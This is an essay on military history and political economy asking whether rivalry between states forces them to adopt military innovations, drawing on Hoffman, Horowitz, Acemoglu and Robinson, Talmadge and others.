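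Wallenstein claimed that he could support 50,000 men in Germany but not 20,000, since it took a large army to frighten people into paying. Armies therefore grew partly to feed themselves, a cause unrelated to forts or drill. Generals chose their routes according to where food remained. When it ran out, soldiers deserted, and Gustavus Adolphus lost at least half his army during three months outside Wallenstein's camp near Nuremberg in 1632.

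France rejected military contractors because, after decades of civil war, it feared that generals would become too powerful, but its own officials could not cope. Parrott argues that the war made French administration worse. It improved after 1660, when peace came and some prosperity returned.

Yet Parrott accepts part of the compulsion view. Clever tactics could not save a heavily outnumbered army, and Parrott thinks the size of the Habsburg forces made a comparable effort by Sweden and France "inevitable". On this account, rivalry could force a ruler to raise a larger army but could not give him the means to feed or control it.

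### Did stronger states come first?

Causation may also run the other way, with richer and better organised states making larger armies possible. Parker concedes much of this. Europe's population almost doubled between 1450 and 1600, and its total wealth also grew. In the mid-sixteenth century only ten European cities had more than 60,000 people, so an army of 50,000 was the size of a large city. It needed 50,000 loaves a day and roads that mostly did not exist. Replacing knights with pikemen had removed one limit on army size, because a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week's wages, but about fifty years passed before armies began to grow substantially.

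Growth also stopped twice while the rivalry continued. Armies were no larger in the 1570s than in the 1530s, and the wars of the 1760s and 1780s involved no more men than those of the 1700s. Rulers may have already reached the limit of what they could pay for and organise, which would explain why rivalry alone did not keep armies growing.

Administrative reforms came in waves in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century, at about the same times as armies grew, so the timing does not show which caused the other. Parker later suggested that war and the state developed together, like the two strands of DNA. That is plausible, but it abandons the claim that military change came first. Parrott and Ágoston still list the question of which came first among the three main controversies over the thesis.

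### One revolution or several

Jeremy Black, a prolific critic of the thesis, objects to its dates. In a passage that Parker quotes, Black argues that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that Roberts picked a century of "limited change" between two more important periods. The table partly supports this, since the French army grew most after 1660.

Parker argues that the separate changes first came together at Lützen, in Saxony, where Gustavus Adolphus died fighting Wallenstein in November 1632. Both sides drew up musketeers in ranks, supported by field guns. Archaeologists examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave there and found that more of the men had died from bullets than from blades. Those 47 are a small share of the more than 6,000 men who died that day, however, and Parrott thinks cavalry fighting on the wings usually decided battles from Lützen onwards.

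Rogers proposes replacing the single revolution with several bursts of rapid change, separated by slower development. Foot soldiers displaced knights in the first half of the fourteenth century, siege guns became able to breach walls in the 1420s to 1440s, and fortifications restored the defenders' advantage in the 1520s to 1540s. The changes in drill and administration that Roberts described came last. Rogers takes the model from a theory of how species evolve, and Parker has since adopted Rogers's model. It addresses Black's complaint fairly well, and it fits the idea that rivalry drove change, because each burst upset a balance that the losing side then tried to restore. But it describes the pace of change and doesn't explain why a particular state did or didn't respond.

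### What rivals copied from each other

European armies copied one another in several well-documented cases. A fourteenth-century chronicler wrote that the Scots who fought on foot at Bannockburn in 1314 were imitating the Flemings, who had beaten French knights that way at Courtrai in 1302. The English learned from their defeat by the Scots, and the French then imitated the English. Dutch drill spread through an illustrated manual of 1607, which soon appeared in French, German, English and Danish. Volley fire helped Gustavus Adolphus win at Breitenfeld in September 1631, and according to Parker his enemies used it against him at Lützen fourteen months later.

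Armies that used similar methods did not necessarily copy each other. An Ottoman chronicler described janissaries firing by ranks in 1595, the same year Maurice held his first mass drill, but nobody has shown that either army learned the method from the other.

France's experience with the longbow fits less well with the idea that states had to copy their rivals. English archers destroyed a much larger French army at Crécy in 1346, and the French tried many times to raise archers of their own. Charles VI, king from 1380, began to impose universal training with the bow but gave it up because, a chronicler explained, the common archers, if they had gathered together, "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles". The French lost over 1,600 knights at Agincourt in 1415, and Rogers attributes many of their defeats to the lack of good infantry. They never raised archers to match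 the English, but by 1453 they had won the war with cannon.

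## The case that only some kinds of rivalry drive innovation

Rulers across Europe and Asia often fought each other, but only western Europeans kept improving gunpowder weapons from about 1400 to 1800. Frequent war alone does not explain this difference. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (Hoffman, 2015) reports that between 1500 and 1799 France was at war with foreign enemies 52 per cent of the time and China 56 per cent. Yet Chinese soldiers still carried matchlocks in the late eighteenth century, although European armies had replaced them with the more reliable flintlock by about 1700.

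War was common among premodern societies everywhere, as Scheidel (2017) observes in a review with the same title as Hoffman's book, so Hoffman has to explain what made European wars different. In an earlier article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he had already attributed the difference to Europe's form of competition, a winner-take-all tournament.

### Why rulers fight and how much they spend

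European princes grew up expecting to fight. At seven, the future Philip IV of Spain could besiege a toy fortress with a model of his father's army, and at eight the future Louis XIII of France was firing real muskets. A victorious king gained glory, territory or trade, while his subjects paid most of the cost. Kings also risked little, since Hoffman finds that between 1498 and 1789 no sovereign of a major western European power lost the throne after a defeat, except in a civil war. In this account kings fight mainly out of ambition, whereas in Waltz's they arm because they fear for their survival.

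In Hoffman's tournament model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P. A ruler who decides to fight first pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army and a tax system. The ruler then mobilises z units of soldiers and equipment, each at a political cost c, which is high where taxpayers rebel or nobles obstruct. The chance of winning equals the ruler's share of everything the two sides mobilise. The first ruler's expected gain is therefore:

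P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

One more unit raises the first ruler's chance of winning by about z₂/(z₁ + z₂)². It is worth adding units until that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth no more than the unit costs:

P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁

The second ruler reasons the same way, so P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives the total that both sides mobilise:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

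Spending is high when the prize is valuable and both rulers can raise resources easily. The table shows this for a prize of 100.

| Cost per unit for each ruler | Units each mobilises | Total units | Expected gain before b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 18.75 and 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 and 6.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 8.3 and 8.3 | 16.7 | 25 and 25 |

If the fixed cost is 10, two rulers with unit costs of 1 both expect to come out ahead, so they fight. If one ruler's unit cost rises to 3, that ruler's expected gain is only 6.25, less than the fixed cost, and the ruler stays out. The stronger ruler then takes the prize unopposed and mobilises nothing beyond the fixed cost, so the fighting stops. A large difference in the size of the two countries has much the same effect. When both rulers have unit costs of 3, they are as willing to fight as the first pair but mobilise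 only a third as much, so wars can be frequent but small.

The model can also include the compulsion that Waltz and Dafoe describe. If a ruler who stays out loses territory worth 5, the weaker ruler in the second row now arms, because fighting brings an expected loss of only 3.75. Hoffman allows for such a penalty and treats it as a reduction in the fixed cost. Fear can bring a weak state into the contest, but the two sides together still mobilise only 25 units.

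### From spending to better weapons

Hoffman argues that before 1800, most military improvements came through learning by doing. Armies tried things in war and kept what worked, and the losers copied the winners. For example, after a disastrous defeat in the Seven Years War (1756–63), the French redesigned their field guns to be lighter and more mobile.

Hoffman compares this process to drawing straws. Each unit that a ruler mobilises buys one draw, and the longest straw that either side draws is the best innovation of the war. If the lengths are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a, then Z draws produce a longest straw with an expected length of:

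a × Z/(Z + 1)

The maximum stands for the limit of what anyone at the time knows how to do. The next pair of rulers draw again, starting from the best innovation of the last war if they can copy it. A new technology improves quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears the limit. Mounted archery, which dates from about 800 BC, had little room left for improvement by the time guns appeared.

The formula gives the direction of spending's effect on innovation but not its size, which depends on how many draws, or chances to innovate, a given sum bought. Nobody knows that number for 1600. With 50 draws the expected best is 98 per cent of the maximum, and with 16.7 it is 94 per cent, so cutting spending by two-thirds hardly matters. If a unit of spending buys only a tenth of a draw, the figures are 83 and 62.5 per cent, and the same cut makes a serious difference.

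Hoffman uses the model to derive four conditions for steady progress in gunpowder weapons. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily on fighting, rely on gunpowder instead of older weapons, and be able to copy new methods easily, even from their enemies. He argues that western Europe met all four continuously from the late Middle Ages. Its main powers were close together and similar in strength, and their rulers could not keep secrets. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, for example, failed to stop the gunsmiths of Nuremberg from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France.

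Weapons that depended on many skills at once were harder to copy. In the eighteenth century, a Swiss founder who had perfected a way of boring cannon from solid metal agreed to take the method from France to Spain. He brought a group of skilled workers and obtained the right to penalise any who left. Assembling such a team was far harder between Europe and East Asia.

### Whether Europe really pulled ahead

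Hoffman uses prices to show that European weapons kept improving. If a pistol becomes cheaper relative to the labour, iron and wood used to make it, gunmakers must be getting more pistols out of the same inputs, provided that they compete and cannot fix prices. In England, the price of pistols relative to spades fell by a factor of about six between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries. Across five series of English and French weapon prices, productivity grew by a median of 0.6 per cent a year, fast enough to double output from the same inputs in about 115 years. In most large sectors of preindustrial economies, productivity grew by 0.1 per cent a year at best, a rate at which doubling takes about 700 years.

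These prices do not reflect improvements in the weapons' performance. Hoffman estimates that French infantry fired 0.2 successful shots per man per minute in 1600 and 2 in 1750. Flintlocks, metal ramrods and paper cartridges made firing faster and more reliable, and bayonets allowed armies to replace pikemen with musketeers. The estimate assumes that matchlocks misfired half the time and flintlocks a third of the time, but more reasonable assumptions would not eliminate a tenfold gain.

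The price evidence is weak in places. French muskets show growth of only 0.1 per cent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the comparison of English muskets with spades is based on seven prices. Taken together, though, the series are good evidence that Europeans got steadily better at making guns.

The comparison with Asia is much weaker, because Hoffman has only a few Asian prices and measures them against the cost of food. On that measure, a Chinese matchlock in 1619 cost about five and a half times as much as an English musket, or about three and a half times after a correction for comparing rice with flour. In silver it cost only twice as much, and the rest of the gap comes from cheap Chinese food. An Indian gun in 1819 cost 54 grams of silver, less than the 74 grams for a British gun exported to Africa around 1800. The Indian gun looks expensive relative to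 food only because British food cost so much. Silver is also an imperfect measure, since it probably bought more in Asia, but these figures cannot establish that European gunmakers were more productive.

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, doubts that Europe had a general lead to explain. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no military superiority outside the Americas until the late eighteenth century. In his account, they expanded by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers and by using the sea, which interested those rulers little.

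Hoffman's best evidence against this concerns forts. In 1568 the Portuguese at Malacca, in south-east Asia, held out against more than 15,000 attackers with over 200 cannon, although the attackers outnumbered them and their allies by ten to one. In the following century the Portuguese strengthened the fort, mainly because they feared the Dutch. The Dutch captured it in 1641 and strengthened it again, mainly because they feared other Europeans. Both had money and lives at stake, so their choices suggest which enemies they thought most dangerous. But the evidence from forts shows a European advantage in sieges and at sea, and Sharman could accept much of that while denying that Europeans could have beaten a large Asian army on land.

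### Guns against horsemen

The historian Kenneth Chase has a simpler explanation for China's lag. China's most dangerous enemies were nomads from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland that runs from Manchuria to the Black Sea, and early guns were of little use against them. China was at war with foreign enemies 56 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1799, but only 3 per cent of the time if wars against nomads are left out.

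For a long time, the best way to fight nomadic mounted archers was with other mounted archers. Nomads had no towns for cannon to batter, and they moved too fast to make good targets. Muskets were awkward to fire from horseback, and infantry who pursued the nomads on foot soon ran out of food. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier with one porter could march for 18 days, and that a march of 31 days required three porters per soldier. Gunners could shelter behind a wagon fort, but the nomads could scatter, and sending the wagons after them took still more supplies.

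Chase's argument is persuasive because it depends on what guns could do on the steppe, which anyone can assess without knowing where guns spread. It is also compatible with the compulsion view. A state under pressure should adopt whatever beats its actual enemies, and for the Ming that was often cavalry and walls. The same reasoning would explain why the Ottomans, who fought on several kinds of frontier, still had 40 to 50 per cent of their army on horseback at the end of the seventeenth century, compared with about 30 per cent in France.

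Hoffman accepts the point about nomads but denies that it is the whole explanation. Chinese garrisons fired cannon and muskets effectively from the Great Wall, and by the late seventeenth century some nomads had cannon of their own. The 3 per cent figure also exaggerates China's lack of practice, because it excludes civil wars, rebellions and fighting against pirates. The founder of the Ming dynasty won a civil war with the help of guns. In the 1590s his successors used them against mutineers in the north-west and against the Japanese in Korea.

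### China's long parity with Europe

Tonio Andrade ties Chinese innovation to the frequency of war and traces the pattern back well before the long peace that began in 1760. China was ahead of Europe in the fourteenth century, fell behind during a quieter period from about 1450, and caught up when heavy fighting resumed around 1550. Andrade calls the period from then until about 1700 an age of parity.

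The dates of particular inventions fit this fairly well. Matchlocks appeared in Europe between about 1450 and 1500 and in China around 1550. European ships had watertight gunports by about 1500, and the Chinese pirate and merchant Zheng Zhilong was building warships with gunports in 1633. His son Koxinga, who fought for the fallen Ming against the Qing, drove the Dutch from their main fort on Taiwan in 1662. According to Andrade, Koxinga's cannon were as good as the Dutch East India Company's, and his soldiers could beat its musketeers.

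Andrade agrees that Dutch ships were better than Chinese war junks and that Koxinga could not cope with crossfire from the fort until a German defector showed him how to build European siege works. Four years after Koxinga's victory, his heirs failed to take another Dutch fort, apparently because nobody on their side still knew the method. Hoffman treats this as evidence of how hard it was to learn from a distant rival.

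Andrade also argues that China did not copy European siege warfare partly because its cities already had walls thick enough to resist bombardment. Officials therefore had less need for the new forts, and the usual Chinese siege tactics worked well against these walls. Older European walls were more vulnerable to cannon. On this view, two regions can fight equally often and still develop different weapons because they started with different defences.

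### Why China was one state and Europe was many

Hoffman's model requires rivals of similar strength, and no state in East Asia matched China. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who invaded Korea in 1592 and 1597 and hoped to go on to Beijing, lamented that he was "unable to conquer China because of a lack of troops". He lost because of China's size, which apparently also discouraged later Japanese rulers from trying again. This supports the model, but his decision to start the war despite China's size counts against it.

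In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) attribute China's unity to the direction its enemies came from. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, while Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

In their model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, and invaders attack at one end or both. An army is strongest at its capital and loses strength with the square of the distance it has to cover. An army of strength M can therefore defend a place at distance t with a strength of:

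M − βt²

Here β measures how hard it is to move and supply troops. If a government leaves too many people unprotected, they overthrow it.

Suppose a continent is a line of length 1 and invaders threaten both ends. If one empire rules it from a capital in the middle, its army must travel 0.5 to reach either frontier and loses 0.25β in strength on the way. If two states rule it from capitals 0.25 from each end, each army loses only 0.0625β, a quarter as much. When armies lose a lot of strength as they travel, two states can defend the continent with fewer resources than one.

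If invaders threaten only one end of the continent, the advantage shifts to the empire. When two states divide the continent, the one nearer the invaders has to stop them with half the continent's taxes while also guarding against its neighbour. An empire can pay for the same defence with everyone's taxes and place its capital near the dangerous frontier. Chinese emperors did roughly this. Either Beijing or Chang'an, both in the north, was the capital for 1,187 of the 1,418 years in which China was united after 221 BC.

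Ko and his co-authors test the Chinese side of the argument using records of nomadic attacks from 220 BC to 1839. In the decade of an attack, China was slightly less likely to be united, presumably because invasions broke up existing states. Over the long run, each additional attack in a decade was associated with an increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability of unity. This is a large effect, since China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks a decade.

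They could not run the same test for Europe because counts of European states are available only by century. They also acknowledge that outside threats cannot explain why the number of European states kept growing after 1100, when those threats had eased. Mountains and farmland may have mattered too. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) bases a model of state formation on them.

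If Ko and colleagues are right, nomads slowed Chinese gunmaking in two ways. They gave emperors a reason to spend on cavalry, as Chase argues, and they helped create an empire so large that few rivals with guns dared to challenge it. Unity benefited ordinary people, since an empire does not have to arm against its own provinces. In 1750 the average European paid the equivalent of 58 grams of silver in tax, compared with about 12 for the average Chinese subject.

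### India, where constant war was not enough

Eighteenth-century India is the clearest test of whether war alone produces innovation. After the Mughal Empire broke up, the states that replaced it fought almost continuously with gunpowder weapons, and their rulers could hire soldiers and buy arms in a busy market. Yet most new weapons and tactics came from Europe, often with French officers whom Indian rulers employed. The main Indian invention was a military rocket.

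Hoffman's explanation matches the last row of the table, in which both rulers fight but neither can raise much. Mysore had perhaps the best tax system in southern India, but as late as 1725 it had no regular tax revenue. Its later ruler Tipu Sultan tried to replace local collectors who had been keeping some of the money, but the new officials did not know what the land was worth. Succession disputes also made victory less valuable, because a winner might soon lose the throne to a relative. The British East India Company could raise resources more easily, and it conquered much of the subcontinent. But Hoffman acknowledges that there are no good figures for Indian tax revenue, so no one can check whether spending was as low as his explanation requires.

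India is weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry makes states adopt weapons than against the claim that it makes them invent new ones. Indian rulers adopted European muskets, drill and officers, and several who could not match the East India Company lost their independence. Waltz expects rivals to copy what works or suffer for it, but he does not expect all of them to invent. Hoffman's evidence shows that a region can have many wars and still contribute few inventions of its own.

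Japan's warlords innovated during a long civil war and stopped after the Tokugawa family united the country. Both views link innovation to rivalry and are consistent with this pattern, so Japan's history does not favor one over the other.

Russia and the Ottoman Empire are more useful cases, because both fought throughout the period and borrowed from western Europe. By Hoffman's count, the Ottomans lost seven of 23 wars between 1500 and 1699 and five of nine in the following century. Over the same periods, Russia's defeats fell from four in eleven wars to two in seventeen. Hoffman credits the conscription of serfs under Peter the Great, which made a large army cheap to raise, while Ottoman sultans were losing control of local revenue. His explanation is plausible, but with so few wars, chance could have produced either change.

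### Do the conditions fit only after the fact?

Hoffman gives a different reason for each region that fell behind: Japan was at peace, India had too little money, and China fought nomads and had no rival of equal strength. His theory has four conditions and covers only a handful of regions, so it is easy to find an unmet condition wherever innovation stopped. The political cost of raising resources is a particular problem because no one can observe it directly. Hoffman infers it largely from tax revenue, so when he says that a ruler spent little because the cost was high, low taxes may be the main evidence for both the low spending and the high cost.

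Estimates of China's tax revenue also differ. Hoffman writes that by the late eighteenth century France and England each collected more total tax than China. Ko and his co-authors put China's revenue in 1780 at 2,769 tons of silver, compared with 1,962 for France and 1,627 for England. Taxes per head were far lower in China, but in Hoffman's model the chances to innovate depend on total spending. If Ko and his co-authors are right, Hoffman's argument has to rely more on how little of their revenue Chinese emperors spent on gunpowder weapons.

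These conditions can still be tested, since historians can measure wars, cavalry and tax receipts without knowing who invented what. The best support comes from changes over time within one country, because geography and culture stay much the same. China improved its guns during both of its periods of heavy gunpowder warfare and more slowly between them, and Japan stopped improving its guns when its wars ended.

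Hoffman acknowledges that the model cannot explain why no one conquered all of Europe, or why gunpowder did not appear a thousand years earlier. Dietz Vollrath titled his review, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, "Dumb Luck in Historical Development".

The nineteenth century is the hardest period for the claim that innovation needs frequent war. The main European powers were at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600 but only 23 per cent between 1850 and 1900, when weapons were improving faster than ever. Hoffman responds by changing the model so that rulers arm first and then bargain over a divisible prize, and improve weapons through research as well as fighting. This is a sensible account of an armed peace, and it fits Chile and Argentina, which rearmed against each other without going to war. But it replaces frequent war as a general requirement with heavy spending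 by rivals who think they might have to fight.

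## The case that money, organisation and domestic politics decide who adopts

Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy repeatedly beat its rivals to new technology. It was the first to develop shell guns and to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. Britain nevertheless remained the stronger naval power. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018) takes this example from Michael Horowitz, who blames disputes within the French navy over how to fit the new ships into its strategy. France had the technology and a dangerous rival, so a lack of pressure can't explain its failure to overtake Britain.

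In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs both money to buy or build a new technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and fight. Other scholars look at rulers, who may fear losing power if the state adopts an innovation. On either view, a threatened state may fail to adopt an innovation even if it badly wants it.

### Two costs of adoption

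Horowitz studies major innovations, which change how leading armed forces fight. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, he dates an innovation's spread from its "demonstration point", when its first user shows other states roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Other states can then try to copy or counter the innovation, ally with a state that has it, join others against that state, or stay neutral.

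*Financial intensity* is the amount of money and other resources that adoption requires. It depends mostly on unit price and is lower for technologies with civilian uses. *Organisational capital* is the armed forces' ability to change their doctrine, education and training. Adopting an innovation takes a lot of this capital when the innovation disrupts what officers regard as their main task or lowers the status of those in charge.

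A state must be able both to afford an innovation and to reorganise for it. Suppose that 40 per cent of states can afford it, 30 per cent can reorganise for it, and the two abilities are unrelated. Only 12 per cent can then adopt it (0.4 × 0.3), compared with 40 per cent if it required no reorganisation. The share would be below 12 per cent if, as Horowitz thinks, the wealthiest states often have inflexible bureaucracies.

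| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Expected spread | Likely response of other states | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very slow, with a long lead for the first user | Countermeasures or alliances | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Limited to states that can pay | Alliance with a state that has it | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven, with newer organisations ahead of older ones | Keeping to older methods | Suicide bombing |
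| Low | Low | Fast and wide, with a short lead | Copying | None |

Armed groups use suicide bombing more than states do. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not, even though it costs very little.

### Carriers, battleships and nuclear weapons

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. As Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and this transformed naval warfare in the Second World War.

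The Soviet Union tried for decades to match American carriers and failed. Its Kiev-class ships, in service from 1975, carried helicopters and short-range jets that took off vertically. The first Soviet carrier that could operate conventional fighters joined the fleet about a year before the country broke up in 1991. Horowitz attributes such failures to the difficulty of having to, at the same time, run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet.

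Most states never tried to adopt carriers. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz's finding that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Union invested heavily in both, so it is hard to say how much of its carrier record reflects inability rather than a choice to spend elsewhere. The Yale reviewer also thinks Horowitz sets the bar for adoption too high, since his standard excludes France's *Charles de Gaulle*, a smaller carrier that launches planes by catapult.

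Battleships made moderate demands on both money and organisation. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906 with a main armament entirely of big guns, made older battleships second-rate. This helped Germany, which started behind Britain but gained on it because it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. An existing lead can therefore be a handicap, which is hard to see from looking only at how threatened each state was.

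Nuclear weapons are expensive, but even a crude bomb is so destructive that its owner hardly needs to reorganise its armed forces. Many states that could have built one allied with the United States instead. South Korea, for example, had a nuclear programme but, according to the Yale reviewer, abandoned it once the United States extended its protection. Horowitz expected the cost to fall as information spread and more scientists gained experience, and a state can also pay over many years.

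North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, despite having one of the world's poorest economies. The bomb's high cost may have delayed the test but did not prevent it. The Yale reviewer suggests that a state which really wants an innovation will get it. One case can't establish that, but North Korea's is hard to reconcile with a theory based on capacity.

### Can anyone measure organisational capital in advance?

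Horowitz measures a military's organisational capital in three ways. The first is how broadly the military defines its main task in internal documents, since a broader definition should make change easier. The second is how much it spends on experiments, according to its budgets. The third is its age, measured as the time since the state last changed regime or lost a major war, on the theory that old organisations become rigid.

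Researchers can collect all of this before anyone knows who will adopt an innovation, so the theory is testable in principle. But the measure of age predicts carrier adoption poorly. In the 1940s the United States had gone much longer than the Soviet Union without a change of regime or a lost war, yet it mastered carriers and the Soviet Union did not. Horowitz can reply that the US Navy experimented more, but then age explains little of the difference.

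An old organisation may also have lasted because it was good at adapting. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, critics of Horowitz's work on terrorist groups argue that age is a poor measure of flexibility and that size would be better. Horowitz also infers how much organisational capital an innovation requires from how much the first state to use it had. If that state had far more than it needed, he will overestimate the barrier for everyone else.

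The Yale reviewer reasonably warns that, without a clear definition of capacity, the argument can become circular, with a state's success taken as proof that it had the capacity to succeed. Horowitz makes a similar, also reasonable, complaint about theories based on threat. Because threats are hard to observe directly, scholars may treat a state's decision to adopt as evidence that it felt threatened.

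### Rulers who block change

Some rulers have the means to adopt an innovation but fear it will weaken their position. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models this fear. Acemoglu and Robinson use "technology" to mean anything that raises output, including railways, factories and better laws, so their argument is more about the economy that supports an army than about the army's weapons.

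In the model, a new technology multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. It also causes upheaval that makes the ruler easier to replace. The ruler decides whether to adopt it, and the citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. The chances of staying in power, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, are:

If the ruler adopts: ½ + μ

If the ruler blocks: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Here μ is the ruler's advantage over challengers, and γ is how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. The final term, α − 1, reflects the citizens' reason to replace a ruler who denies them the extra income. A surviving ruler taxes the larger output, so it pays to adopt when:

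α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The table shows three rulers facing a technology that raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1), with γ equal to 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if adopting | Chance of survival if blocking | Value of adopting and of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 and 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 and 0.70 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 and 1.00 | Adopt |

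Rulers with no advantage over their rivals adopt a new technology because citizens will probably remove them if they don't. Fully secure rulers also adopt, because the upheaval it causes doesn't threaten their hold on power. Rulers between these extremes don't adopt, because they can stay in power without the technology but would lose power in the upheaval.

An outside threat makes blocking less attractive, because a poorer country is easier to invade. Suppose a strong enemy appears, and the ruler's chance of escaping invasion is 55 per cent with the technology and 50 per cent without it. For the ruler in the middle row, adopting is now worth 0.363 (0.66 × 0.55) and blocking is worth 0.35 (0.70 × 0.50), so the ruler adopts.

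However, if γ is 4 instead of 3, blocking is worth 0.40 and the ruler still refuses, despite a roughly even chance of being invaded. A stronger enemy would not change this, because in the model the technology can improve the chance of escaping invasion by a factor of at most α, or 10 per cent here. Outside threats therefore change the decisions only of rulers who were already close to adopting.

Russia is the best historical match. Nicholas I, tsar from 1825 to 1855, held back industry and railways because his government feared they would bring revolutionary workers together. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II built railways and freed the serfs. Russia then industrialised rapidly, and the unrest Nicholas had feared followed, culminating in the revolution of 1905.

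Austria fits less well. Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", but policy changed after the revolutions of 1848, which came largely from within. Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of these cases speculative. Rulers can also compromise, as Prussia's government did in the early nineteenth century when it discouraged industry in general but welcomed the kinds useful to its army.

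### Threats from abroad and at home

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist, argues in his theory of "creative insecurity" that countries innovate more when external threats outweigh tensions at home. Innovation always hurts somebody, and "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation", he says in a feature that Georgia Tech excerpts. A serious foreign threat gives a government reason to override them, because the country needs its own weapons or needs exports to pay for vital imports.

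To test this, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (Taylor, 2018) scores countries from 1, where domestic tensions clearly dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war lower a country's score, while past foreign conflicts and dependence on imported food and energy raise it. Taylor measures innovation mainly by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. Taiwan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Finland improved fastest between 1970 and 2012, and most had an obviously dangerous neighbour.

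Fairly weak evidence supports the mildest version of the compulsion claim, that rivalry encourages adoption. From 1975 to 1995, innovation was more strongly correlated with war than with threats of force, but none of the correlations exceeded 0.35, so conflict accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation (0.35²). Low inequality and few strikes could also result from successful innovation. Patents measure invention, but a state can adopt a weapon that others invented.

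Sometimes the main threat to a ruler at home is the army. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) examines how authoritarian regimes promote officers, train troops, organise command and share information. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to promote loyal officers over able ones and to stop commanders from training together or communicating with each other. These measures make a coup harder but also weaken the army against foreign enemies.

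Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran and Iraq during their 1980–88 war. South Vietnam had American equipment and advisers, but its leaders had good reason to fear coups, and many of its units fought badly. Practices also varied within armies. South Vietnam's 1st Division trained and fought much better than most of the country's other divisions, which suggests that neither culture nor wealth explains why those divisions fought badly.

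Iraq is an especially useful case because its army improved in the later years of the war. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) attributes this to a change in how Saddam Hussein saw the threats he faced. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave his commanders more freedom and allowed large-scale training. Iraq retook Faw in less than two days in April 1988. Better organisation was not the only reason, because Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq also used chemical weapons. Still, Iraq had modern tanks and aircraft throughout the war, and Saddam let the army use them well only after about six years of fighting.

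### Continuous-aim gunnery in the US Navy

Armed forces can resist a useful change even when they have plenty of money and no thought of a coup. *Gunfire at Sea*, an essay by the historian Elting Morison, describes an example. In the 1890s, naval gunners set their guns at a fixed angle, waited for the ship's roll to bring the target into their sights, and tried to fire at the right instant. In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, changed the gearing so that a gunner could raise and lower the gun fast enough to keep it on the target as the ship rolled. He also fitted a telescopic sight that did not move with the recoil.

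In 1899 five American ships, using the older method of aiming, each fired for five minutes at a hulk 1,600 yards away and made two hits between them. Six years later, one American gunner using continuous aim made fifteen hits in a minute at the same range.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington thirteen reports on it in two years. Officials ignored the first ones. They then replied that American guns were as good as British ones, so any problem must lie with the crews. They also said an experiment had proved continuous aim impossible, but they had run it on dry land. At sea, a heavy gun tends to stay still while the ship rolls, which makes the crew's work easier. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice.

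The changes were cheap, so money was not the obstacle. Morison thought that officers had come to identify with their existing equipment and the way of life built around it. Horowitz sees a similar risk today if AI threatens high-status jobs in the US military. In Morison's case, though, the navy had just beaten Spain in 1898 and was in no immediate danger. The episode shows that a capable organisation can resist a clear improvement in peacetime, but it is little evidence of how long the navy could have resisted while losing a war.

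### Does the pressure remain?

Defenders of the compulsion view can accept most of this evidence. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) argues that vulnerable states have reason to copy or counter the leading powers, but that domestic conditions help explain why they don't all do so promptly or in the same way. On this view, obstacles delay adoption or decide which states lose, but they don't remove the pressure to adopt.

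This answer works well for Russia and Iraq, where the danger was visible before the change and resistance weakened after a defeat. It would also work for a state that lost a war because it had failed to adopt a weapon. Factional politics may have led the Mamluks to such a defeat.

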